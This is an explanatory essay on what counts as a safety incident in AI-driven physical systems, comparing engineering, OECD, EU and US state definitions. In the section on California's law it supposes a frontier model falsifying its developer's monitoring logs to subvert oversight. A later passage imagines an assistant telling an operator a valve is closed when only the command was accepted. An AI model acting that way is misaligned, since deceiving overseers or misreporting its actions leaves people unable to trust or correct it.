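# What counts as a safety incident in an AI-driven physical system

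## Harm, hazards and the control loop: the terms a definition needs

An AI-driven physical system is a machine or plant in which software with learned components (trained on data instead of programmed rule by rule) either controls movement directly or advises the person who does. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and chemical plants where such software advises operators. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines the wider field as systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback". A safety incident is an event that a given definition counts as safety-relevant and requires someone to record, whether or not harm followed. Definitions differ, most of all over events that cause no injury or damage.

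In a constructed example, a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement when a child steps out of a doorway into its path. The planner, the software that chooses path and speed, changes neither. A proximity sensor in the bumper then triggers the brakes, and the robot stops a hand's breadth from the child. The child walks on, and the robot finishes its delivery. The manufacturer could fairly say this was not an incident, since it fitted the sensor for exactly this purpose and the sensor worked. But the planner failed to respond to the child, and only the last layer of protection prevented a collision.

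### From hazard to harm

Machinery engineers already have terms for the stages of such an event. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines them in *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, its basic standard on machinery safety. The draft is not yet in force, and its catalogue entry lists April 2027 as the publication date. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. On the pavement, the moving robot is the hazard, and the hazardous situation begins when the child steps into its path. The bumper interrupted this sequence at the last stage before harm.

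*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) turns the same chain into a formal test. It defines a hazardous situation as a state *s* that exposes a person *p* to a hazard *h*. A command is then safe if no foreseeable hazardous situation holds in any state the robot passes through while carrying it out. The delivery fails this test, although nobody was hurt, because one of its states put a child in front of a moving robot. But the same delivery passes if nobody listed children in doorways among the foreseeable hazardous situations.

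The ISO draft restricts harm to people and excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. That is too narrow for robots on a public street. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* describes a Serve Robotics robot that shattered the glass panel of a bus shelter. The company reported no injuries, so the crash caused no harm under the ISO definition. System safety engineers take a broader view. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and includes property and environmental damage among the losses. The broader sense is more useful here, so harm means actual injury, death, or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment.

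"Hazard" also has two readings, and the choice between them matters more. ISO's draft allows a hazard, such as the motion of a heavy part, to be permanently present during normal use. On that reading, every working robot constantly presents a hazard, so the presence of one cannot identify an incident. The other reading comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes the STPA handbook, which defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. One example is a robot moving while a person stands within its stopping distance. Such a hazard begins and ends, a log can record it, and an engineer can turn it into a rule that the robot must never move while a person is within that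 distance. An incident definition needs this second reading, in which a hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in the surroundings.

### Whether an incident needs a loss

A near miss is an unplanned event that caused no harm but could have done so in slightly different circumstances. Engineers broadly agree on this definition, but not on whether a near miss is an incident.

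ISO's draft does not include "incident" among its defined terms, but according to a note elsewhere in the text, an incident that resulted in harm can be called an accident and one that did not can be called a near miss. In a glossary of process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and releases in chemical plants), the US National Academies likewise use "incident" for an unusual or unexpected event that resulted in serious injury or significant damage, or could have.

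The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses "incident" and "near miss" less consistently. In explanatory material on near misses, AIChE separates the two, writing that most operating companies investigate incidents and many also collect near-miss reports. One of its examples of a near miss is an operator on his rounds who finds the caps missing from several sample points, with no release. Yet AIChE's *Near-Miss Incident* joins the words and covers unsafe conditions that activated one or more layers of protection. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* also has two entries for "near miss". One includes events that could plausibly have caused only an interruption to operations, while the other requires possible harm or loss.

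Whether the robot case counts as a safety incident therefore depends on the definition. Under ISO's note, it is a near miss and therefore an incident. Under the National Academies' wording, it is one only if the robot was heavy and fast enough to injure the child seriously. AIChE's "near-miss incident" fits almost exactly, because the bumper is a layer of protection that was activated. Under Thomas's definition, no accident took place.

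The argument for counting such events is that harm is a poor gauge of danger when harm is rare. ISO's draft warns designers against presuming a low risk from a short accident history, and AIChE regards near misses as good indicators of conditions that could end in a severe incident. The objection is that there may be too many events to count usefully. A robot that works in crowds may trip its bumper fifty times a day against bags and ankles, and an investigator can learn very little from a log with fifty incidents a day. A definition seems to address both points if it excludes cases where the bumper is the ordinary means of stopping and counts those where the bumper had to act because the ordinary means did not.

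An incident does not need a broken part either. After one of Coco's delivery robots crashed in Chicago, a company representative said in a statement that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction" and called it the first incident of its kind in more than a million miles, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The company's remedy was extra training for its remote operators.

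### The control loop

To name what went wrong, we need to know where in the machine it happened. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a controller as having a process model, which is its stored representation of the thing it controls, and an algorithm that chooses actions based on that model. Sensor feedback keeps the model up to date. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A deployed machine has further parts around that core, and the whole loop runs as follows.

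1. **Sensing.** Cameras, laser scanners and wheel encoders measure the surroundings and the machine.
2. **State estimate.** Software merges the measurements into a picture: a child, two metres ahead, moving left.
3. **Decision.** The planner picks an action that suits the picture.
4. **Policy check.** Separate software compares the planned action with the limits and permissions that people have set.
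5. **Actuation.** The command becomes physical movement, force, heat, flow or current.
6. **Automatic protection.** A bumper, relief valve or emergency brake acts without waiting for anyone.
7. **Display to people.** Screens, alarms and logs inform the operator, the person who supervises, directs or relies on the system while it runs.
8. **Human override.** The operator, or a bystander with access to a stop button, halts or corrects the machine.

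Thomas gives an example of an error that enters at the first step and passes through the rest. As a spacecraft lander deploys its legs, vibration produces a touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer's stored picture now wrongly shows the craft on the ground. The computer disables the thrusters, which would be the right decision if the craft had landed, and the lander crashes.

Obi and colleagues built a policy check for robots that take spoken or written commands through a large language model. Before the robot moves, the check authorizes the command, rejects it, or defers to a person for missing information. An authorized command runs under a contract specifying conditions that must hold in every state, preconditions for particular actions, and conditions that force a halt.

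The limits that a policy check enforces usually include the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions of place, speed, weather and time in which an automated system is designed to work. These conditions are hard to specify in enough detail. Hawkins and colleagues point out that "wall" is too coarse an entry for an office robot, because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent wall, and that "people" is too coarse for a shuttle bus, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

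An automated vehicle that cannot continue, perhaps because it has left its operational design domain, should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. Some risk remains because stopping can itself create a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues identify stopping and waiting as a possible obstruction hazard in their analysis of a robot, and they note that a car that stops at a roundabout for a falsely detected cyclist could cause a rear-end collision.

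### Seven kinds of failure and their places

| Place on the loop | Kind of failure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| State estimate | Stale-state operation | The system acts on a picture of the world that is too old for the action |
| Policy check | Policy bypass | The system operates outside a limit or permission, dangerous at that moment or not |
| Actuation | Unsafe actuation | A physical action creates a hazard because it is wrong, missing, mistimed or of the wrong duration |
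| Automatic protection | Failed mitigation | A protective measure is absent, late, ineffective or harmful when the situation calls for it |
| Display to people | Misleading output | Information gives an operator a false picture on which a safety decision depends |
| Display to people | Loss of observability | Operators or monitors can no longer tell what the system is doing or what condition it is in |
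| Human override | Override failure | A person tries to stop or correct the system and the attempt does not take effect in time |

Sensing and decision have no row of their own. A machine's stored picture can be up to date and still wrong, as the lander's was. Such an error becomes a safety matter when it reaches the wheels or the operator's screen, where it counts as unsafe actuation or misleading output. Hawkins and colleagues similarly define a hazardous scenario by the task, the state of the environment and the decision. They leave out the machine's stored picture, which they regard as a hypothesis about the cause. The delivery robot shows why that is sensible. Its picture may have lacked the child, or the planner may have kept going even though the child was in the picture. A witness sees the same near miss either way, and the recorded event is unsafe actuation, followed by a mitigation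 that worked.

One event can also belong in several rows. On September 19, 2008, the pilots of a Learjet 60 were aborting a takeoff in South Carolina when a tire explosion damaged the landing gear sensors. According to Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, the computer treated the aircraft as in flight, so it ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and instead increased thrust. This event was both an unsafe actuation and an override failure. Thomas adds that the accident had many factors, and that the control system operated "exactly as designed".

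### Kinds that people confuse

A frozen camera can lead to stale-state operation, misleading output or loss of observability. If the planner keeps steering by the last frame, that is stale-state operation. If the remote operator's screen shows the frozen frame as live video, that is misleading output. If the screen goes black, the operator has no usable picture, which is a loss of observability. A frozen frame under a large warning that the video is ten seconds old is also a loss of observability, because the operator knows not to trust it.

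Failed mitigation is the failure of an automatic protective action, while override failure is the failure of one that a person starts. In ISO's draft, "a single human action" initiates an emergency stop. The same broken part can cause either kind of failure. If worn brakes fail to hold after the bumper triggers, that is failed mitigation, and if they fail to hold after someone presses the stop button, it is override failure. Interlocked guards are harder to classify because a person moves the gate. When a worker opens a gate to clear a jam, the machine should stop. If it keeps running, that is failed mitigation, because the worker opened the gate to reach the jam, not to stop the machine.

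Policy bypass is easy to mistake for unsafe actuation because the two often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A robot that strays onto an empty road has broken a limit without endangering anyone, while a robot that nearly hits a child may have stayed within all its limits.

### What learned components change

Failures in conventional components are often easy to detect. A process crashes, a wire breaks and the voltage drops, or a self-test returns an error code. But an image classifier that was never trained on translucent walls still returns an answer when shown one, in the usual format and at the usual speed, possibly with a high confidence score. That score offers limited reassurance because it comes from the same network that made the mistake.

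The standard vocabulary fits such errors only loosely. ISO's draft defines a failure as a loss of the ability to perform as required, but the classifier was never able to detect that wall, so it lost no ability. The draft's term "fault" fits better, because a fault can stem from a deficiency in specification or design. Under either term, no event marks when the error occurred, so an incident log filled automatically from error codes will not record it.

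A second program that checks the first does not fully remove the problem if the checker is also a learned component. In Obi and colleagues' gate, fixed rules make the final decision, but a language model first lists the hazards the rules apply to. If the model lists a hazard that has no matching template, the gate defers. If the model misses a hazard and nothing else raises a flag, no rule fires and the gate authorizes by default.

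Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, observe that a perception model that is benign on its own can be hazardous once it drives actuators, and that physical dynamics can amplify an error before anything corrects it. The machine's sensor data does not always establish what happened afterwards. In 2016 a toddler and a Knightscope security robot with nearly 30 sensors collided at a shopping centre, and Gizmodo's *shopping centre suspends security robot after it clobbered a toddler* (2016) reports two conflicting accounts. The company maintained that the boy ran backward into the robot, and that the machine should have registered a vibration if it had run over his foot. It still filed an incident report because a child had been hurt, which was known without the robot's data.

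## How AI laws and incident databases define an incident

Knightscope filed its report because a child was hurt, and most definitions of an AI incident are also based on harm. They differ over which harms count, how severe the harm must be, and whether an event that caused no harm can qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and events that could have.

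### Actual harm and plausible harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that drafts common policy standards, gives actual and potential harm separate names. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out its definitions, which draw on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident has four elements:

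1. an event, a circumstance or a series of events;
2. the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems;
3. a direct or indirect causal link from the second element to a harm;
4. a harm of a listed kind, namely injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

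In the OECD definition, "use" includes misuse and use outside the intended purpose, so an incident does not require a malfunction. An indirect link to harm is enough, so the definition also covers software that only gives advice. If a plant operator follows a bad recommendation and a vessel ruptures, the software indirectly led to the harm. Harm need not be physical, since health includes mental health and property includes financial losses. The delivery robot that shattered a bus shelter in Chicago caused an AI incident under the OECD definition, although it caused no harm as ISO defines the term.

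An AI hazard has the same elements except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda count near misses as AI hazards, which makes the term broader than "hazard" in the sense of a system state. A robot moving too close to a person, the near miss that follows, and the flaw in the software's training that made it likely can all be AI hazards. A count of AI hazards therefore does not measure how often a person came close to injury.

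The OECD also defines a serious AI incident, which includes any death, and an AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. None of these definitions is binding, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that each jurisdiction can choose which incidents and hazards to address.

### Near harm, and who prevented it

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, puts harm and near harm in one category. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The database's editors follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or credible near harm to people, property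 or the environment, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To test causation, the editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

"Near harm" is narrower here than "near miss" is in engineering. The AI system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system must have prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. Their counterexample is a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, which usually isn't near harm because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

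The delivery robot that stopped a few inches from a child would probably fail this test, because the bumper was a built-in safeguard. If a passer-by had pulled the child away, the same planner error would have counted. The test keeps routine stops out of a public archive, but it also excludes planner errors that an engineer would want to record.

Atherton and McGregor write that an AI system may include its human operators, but that the factor preventing the harm must come from outside the system. This leaves unclear whether an operator whose job is to watch a robot and cut its power counts as an outside factor or as one of the system's safeguards.

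When a source describes a danger but no qualifying event, the editors file it as an "issue". They presume that a model error does not qualify if it occurs only in testing and has no consequences. They can use only public sources, which often leave the outcome unclear. In an older classification by the AI Incident Database, 41 incidents involved harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were labeled "unclear/unknown".

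### Serious harm with a deadline

The European Union attaches a legal duty to its definition. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces product rules. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes AI safety components in regulated products and AI for listed uses such as critical infrastructure. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, survey how laws and databases handle incidents, and they quote the Act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

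- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues note, the Act never defines "incident" on its own, so an event counts only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. This threshold is higher than the OECD's for an ordinary AI incident, which includes a bruise from a robot arm. A bruise is hardly serious harm to health under the Act. A disruption of critical infrastructure must also be "irreversible", which excludes a good deal. If faulty software shuts down a pumping station and engineers restore the supply that evening, the provider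 can argue that the disruption was reversible, however serious it was.

Providers probably do not have to file these reports yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It did not postpone Article 73 by name, and an online edition of the article still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it covers few systems until the classification rules apply. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank,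 gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty itself. Most systems that reach the market before those dates will come under the Act only if their designs later change significantly.

The amendment moved machinery, including industrial robots, to a part of the Act's annex whose products are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the Act. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery rules that reflect Article 73 and other provisions, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Exactly what a robot maker will have to report won't be known until the Commission adopts them.

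The duty may not cover some robot software. According to the amendment's preamble, AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for automation or performance optimisation does not qualify. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the software planning a robot arm's path is not a safety component, even if an error in it breaks someone's wrist.

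The European Commission missed the 2 August 2025 deadline that *Article 73* set for its guidance on serious AI incidents. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*), but Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The delay matters because the draft explains how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident and when a provider becomes aware of one. Companies will need to know both to work out whether they must report and by when.

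### Deception without an injury

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
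3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report such an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

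The first three items require harm, but the deception clause does not. For example, if a model falsifies its developer's monitoring logs in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nothing else has happened. It makes sense to treat deception differently from other failures because developers notice most problems through monitoring, and a model that defeats the monitoring may also hide the evidence for every later report.

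The clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so a laboratory does not have to report a successful stress test. It also leaves the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased", which is far harder to establish than an injury.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, uses California's term and definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues describe the change as a departure from critical harm thresholds. Like California's law, the amended act also covers deception that causes no injury.

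Neither law covers much of what happens in factories or on streets. A company that runs a small vision network on a robot arm does not develop frontier models. If a frontier model makes a robot's decisions, an injury could fall under the item on loss of control, but only if the developer had lost control of the model. An ordinary mistake about where a worker's hand is would not obviously qualify.

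### Three events under each definition

Three invented events show how much the choice of definition matters. In the first, a factory robot arm with learned vision software fails to recognize a worker's hand and crushes it, and the worker needs surgery. In the second, AI software at a chemical plant shows a tank as half full when it is nearly overflowing. A technician from another unit happens to notice the real level in the gauge glass and closes the feed valve in time. In the third, a maintenance crew doing a monthly test finds that the arm's protective stop, which should halt the arm when someone enters its work area, does not work. Nobody knows when it failed, but nobody has entered the area since the last test.

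| Definition | Arm crushes a hand | False display caught in time | Dead stop found at a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Yes: injury | No: no harm | No: no harm |
| OECD, AI hazard | Already an AI incident | Yes: near miss | Yes: injury was plausible |
| AI Incident Database | Yes: harm | Yes: an outsider prevented the harm | No: no chain of events came close to harm |
| EU, serious incident | Yes: serious harm to health | No: none of the four outcomes | No: none of the four outcomes |
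| SB 53 and RAISE | No, unless a developer lost control of a frontier model | No: an error, without deception of a developer | No: no harm and no deception |

Some of these answers depend on further facts. The EU entry for the crushed hand applies the Act's definition, but forthcoming machinery requirements may change the duty. The AI Incident Database can include the first two events only if a public source describes them, and a chemical company has little reason to publicize a tank that did not overflow. If the plant's own high-level alarm had closed the valve, the database would usually leave the event out.

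The failed protective stop may not involve AI at all, since it may be a simple relay with no learned component. The failure still fits the OECD's wording for a hazard, because using the arm without a working stop could plausibly injure someone. Perset and Aranda also include an AI system's operating context among the possible sources of a hazard. The database could file the failure as an issue at most.

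The dead stop should not be excluded just because a test revealed it. The monthly test found a failure that already existed on a machine in use, and the arm had run for up to a month without a protection that its designers thought necessary. SB 53 excludes deception in evaluations, but that case is different because an evaluation designed to provoke deception creates the behaviour it observes. Only the OECD's term "AI hazard" clearly covers the dead stop, and the OECD's definitions do not require anyone to report it.

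### The case for waiting for harm

A crushed hand leaves a medical record that people outside the company can check. To decide whether the false display could have caused an overflow, the company has to estimate how fast the tank was filling, how much room remained, and whether the operator would have noticed on his own. The company would often prefer to conclude that nothing needs reporting. A reporting duty backed by penalties is also fairer when it depends on a fact that both sides can establish.

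Injured people also report incidents that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Cloud services differ greatly from factories, but events without harm are probably even harder to detect, because nobody has an injury to complain about. Harm-based rules also keep the number of reports low. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a wider reporting duty may increase the burden on companies and authorities, especially if someone has to review each report by hand.

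Still, harm-based definitions can be hard to apply, because people can dispute whether an injury was serious or whether software indirectly led to it. Whether a failure causes harm also often depends on luck. Suppose the arm's vision software keeps failing in the same way, and each faulty swing has a 1 in 200 chance that a hand is in the path. On average, the first injury comes at the 200th faulty swing, so a harm-based rule produces no reports of the 199 before it. A regulator who receives only the injury report may think it was a freak accident, even though the arm had been failing for weeks.

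Formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Ezell and colleagues still define an AI agent incident as requiring harm, although they consider their method of analysis suitable for hazards too. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. Some of the researchers they survey want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, regardless of severity. Others argue that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in aggregate. Sidhu and colleagues leave open at what point an event becomes a near miss and whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many.

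Harm is the better criterion when a company would otherwise have to guess what might have happened. The failed stop control requires no guess, because the crew pressed a button or broke a light beam, the arm kept moving, and anyone can repeat the test. A definition could count that failure as an incident without asking how close anyone came to injury.

### Safety as more than a tally of harm

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, challenge the use of harm as the measure of safety. Car makers usually work from ISO 26262, a standard that defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of injury to people. They argue that this definition was workable because a human driver handled everything else, such as noticing that a road was closed, making way for fire engines, obeying traffic law, and recognizing when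 the weather was too bad to continue. A driverless vehicle has to do all of this itself, and it can fail at these tasks without injuring anyone.

Their best evidence comes from San Francisco, where emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work. The fire department later raised the number to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person, but the robotaxis delayed responders and distracted them from emergencies. In many such cases, a vehicle may stop because it cannot handle the situation, which lowers its own risk of a crash but raises the risk for whoever is waiting for the fire engine. A record of injuries involving the vehicle would not capture that added risk.

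A tally of net harm can also improve while something unacceptable gets worse. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and a car that rolls through stop signs because a study has shown that this prevents rear-end collisions. Many people would reject both, even though they would look good on net harm.

They therefore propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, which are limits that affected people and institutions place on risk or on other aspects of the system. One such constraint requires a vehicle to leave the travel lane when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is near, whatever collision risk the vehicle's software calculates. They also widen "loss" to include damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities".

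One can object, with some justification, that such wide terms blur duties and would swamp regulators with reports. A traffic jam is a negative societal externality, and Koopman and Widen's list of safety problems includes robotaxis that draw passengers away from safer public transport. No company could file an incident report about that loss of passengers, because there is no event to report. Vague terms also make evasion easier, and Koopman and Widen themselves warn that companies focused on compliance read definitions in whatever way burdens them least.

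This reply does not defeat the proposal, which redefines engineering terms rather than legal ones. An engineer can record a breach of a constraint without reporting it to a regulator. A legal duty to report every societal externality would be unworkable, but a duty to report each time a vehicle obstructs a fire engine would be quite specific and need not produce a flood of reports. San Francisco's fire department was able to compile such cases itself.

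## Outputs that mislead the people in charge

When software only informs or advises, the failure is a misleading output, and a person performs the dangerous act. The failure is therefore harder to see than a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

A misleading output leads to harm through what people believe, decide and do. Suppose a screen at a chemical plant shows a nearly overflowing tank as half full. The operator believes there is room, decides to keep filling, and leaves the feed valve open. This sequence can stop at any step. An operator who distrusts the sensor may not believe the screen, and one whose batch is finished will close the valve anyway. To classify the event, an investigator therefore has to find out what the operator believed and did, as well as what the screen showed.

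An output can mislead in several ways, and the same tank can illustrate them all.

| Form | What the operator sees | What is true | What the operator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | Level 50% | Level 97% | Keep filling |
| False alarm | "Tank overfull" | Level 50% | Shut down for nothing, or learn to ignore the alarm |
| Omission | A shift summary with twelve accurate entries | The outlet is blocked, which the summary leaves out | Start filling |
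| False precision | Level 82.4% | The estimate can be wrong by 15 points | Add another 10% and overflow the tank |
| Command shown as result | "Feed valve closed" | The valve received the command and stuck open | Walk away |

Omission is probably the hardest kind of misleading output to notice, because everything on the screen is correct. Frozen displays and missing alarms can also mislead, but they raise further questions about timing and monitoring.

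### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

The last form in the table is much older than AI. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should have when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It then failed to close when the pressure fell, and coolant escaped through it. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. BTW Media reports that the leak lasted about two hours and twenty-two minutes, until operators closed a second valve downstream.

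The light correctly showed the state of the signal, but the operators needed to know whether the valve was closed. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists inadequate instrumentation among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for the valve's position.

The light was one of several causes. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the accident would have remained relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on in its early stages. But the commission did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It found that the operators' training was greatly deficient and that their procedures were confusing enough to lead them to the wrong actions. Other instruments indicated a leak, including through falling coolant pressure and hot drain piping, but none directly showed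 the valve's position.

A language model could easily mistake an accepted command for a completed action. Suppose an assistant sends a close command to a valve, receives the reply "command accepted", and tells the operator that the valve is closed. An engineer can look up how an indicator light is wired, but the operator can't tell from the assistant's message that nobody measured the valve's position.

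### A test for misleading output

Every model makes errors, and most are harmless. An output counts as misleading, for the purpose of a safety incident, if it meets three conditions:

1. The output was false or materially incomplete.
2. A safety decision depended on it.
3. A competent operator who knew the truth would have acted differently.

The first condition covers what an output leaves out as well as what it states. The relief-valve light meets this condition because it gave no information about the valve itself. A safety decision is one where the wrong choice, which may be to do nothing, can create a hazard or leave one in place.

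The third condition compares the action the output called for with the action the truth called for. A "competent" person has the normal training for the job but not the benefit of hindsight. A written procedure can often settle the comparison. If the procedure requires operators to close the feed at 90%, an operator who knew the tank was at 97% would have closed it.

At Three Mile Island, operators who knew the valve was open would have closed the one downstream. Whether they should have worked out that it was open from the other instruments may matter for blame, but it doesn't matter for the test, which assumes an operator who already knows the truth. Without that assumption, a company could dismiss almost any misleading display by finding another gauge that the operator might have read.

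### Ordinary errors and errors caught in time

A display that reads 52% when the tank is at 50% fails the third condition, because the operator would do the same thing either way. Other errors fail the second condition. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It lists the risk that a wrong prediction leads someone to replace equipment too early. That wastes money but creates no hazard. Engineers should still log such errors, since they show how accurate the model is. But if each one counted as a safety incident, the number of incidents would mostly reflect how often the software ran.

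An error can meet all three conditions even if someone catches it in time. The false tank display met them, but it was a near miss because a technician noticed the real level before the tank overflowed.

An event is harder to classify when the operator himself doubts the screen and checks the gauge glass before acting. The classification should depend on the plant's normal practice. If operators always read the gauge glass before filling, the decision never depended on the screen alone, and a routine check caught an ordinary error. If he looked only because something smelled odd, the next operator may not look, and the event is a near miss. A check that appears in the procedure but that nobody carries out shouldn't count as normal practice, because otherwise a company could reclassify its near misses as ordinary errors by adding a check to the manual.

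Three Mile Island shows what can happen when people fail to act on a near miss. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the plant's steam system, had studied an earlier accident in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. The consequences were not serious, but he warned that they could be under other circumstances. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that he wrote his memorandum 13 months before the accident there and that it led to no new instructions.

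### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm rarely meets the second condition on its own, because stopping a healthy machine is usually safe. It does when the response is dangerous, such as hard braking in traffic. But false alarms can be very common even when a detector seems excellent.

Suppose a detector looks for a fault that is present in 1 case in 1,000. Its sensitivity is 99%, so it flags 99 of every 100 real faults. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags 1 of every 100 healthy machines. In 100,000 checks, the numbers work out as follows:

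- 100 machines have the fault, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 99,900 machines are healthy, and the detector flags 999 of them.
- The detector therefore raises 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are right, or about 9%.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the detector's error rates with the base rate, meaning how common the fault is:

P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

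The figure is low because the fault is rare. If 1 machine in 10 were faulty, the same detector would be right in about 92% of its alarms. When the fault occurs in 1 case in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half the alarms to be right.

This detector is far more reliable when it passes a machine than when it raises an alarm, because only 1 of the 98,902 machines it passes has the fault. A vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate, since it gives the right answer in 99,000 of the 100,000 checks. An operator who hears that figure may wrongly assume that each alarm is 99% likely to be real.

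A second detector with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Alarms raised by both would be correct about 91% of the time. But two models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes. It is safer to use a different kind of evidence, and CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against sources such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

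### Can many false alarms make one incident?

At 1,000 checks a day, operators would see about ten false alarms and one real one. After a month and some 300 false alarms, they may start finishing other work before they respond. If a real alarm then goes unanswered, the machine could injure someone.

If an investigator applies the test to each alarm separately, none qualifies, even though the alarm system clearly contributed to the injury. The last alarm was true, so it fails the first condition. The earlier ones were false, but no safety decision depended on any one of them.

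It is better to treat the stream of alarms as a single output, which meets the test. The stream signalled faults that did not exist hundreds of times. The safety decision of how quickly to respond to an alarm depended on it, and a competent operator who knew that the last alarm was real would have responded at once.

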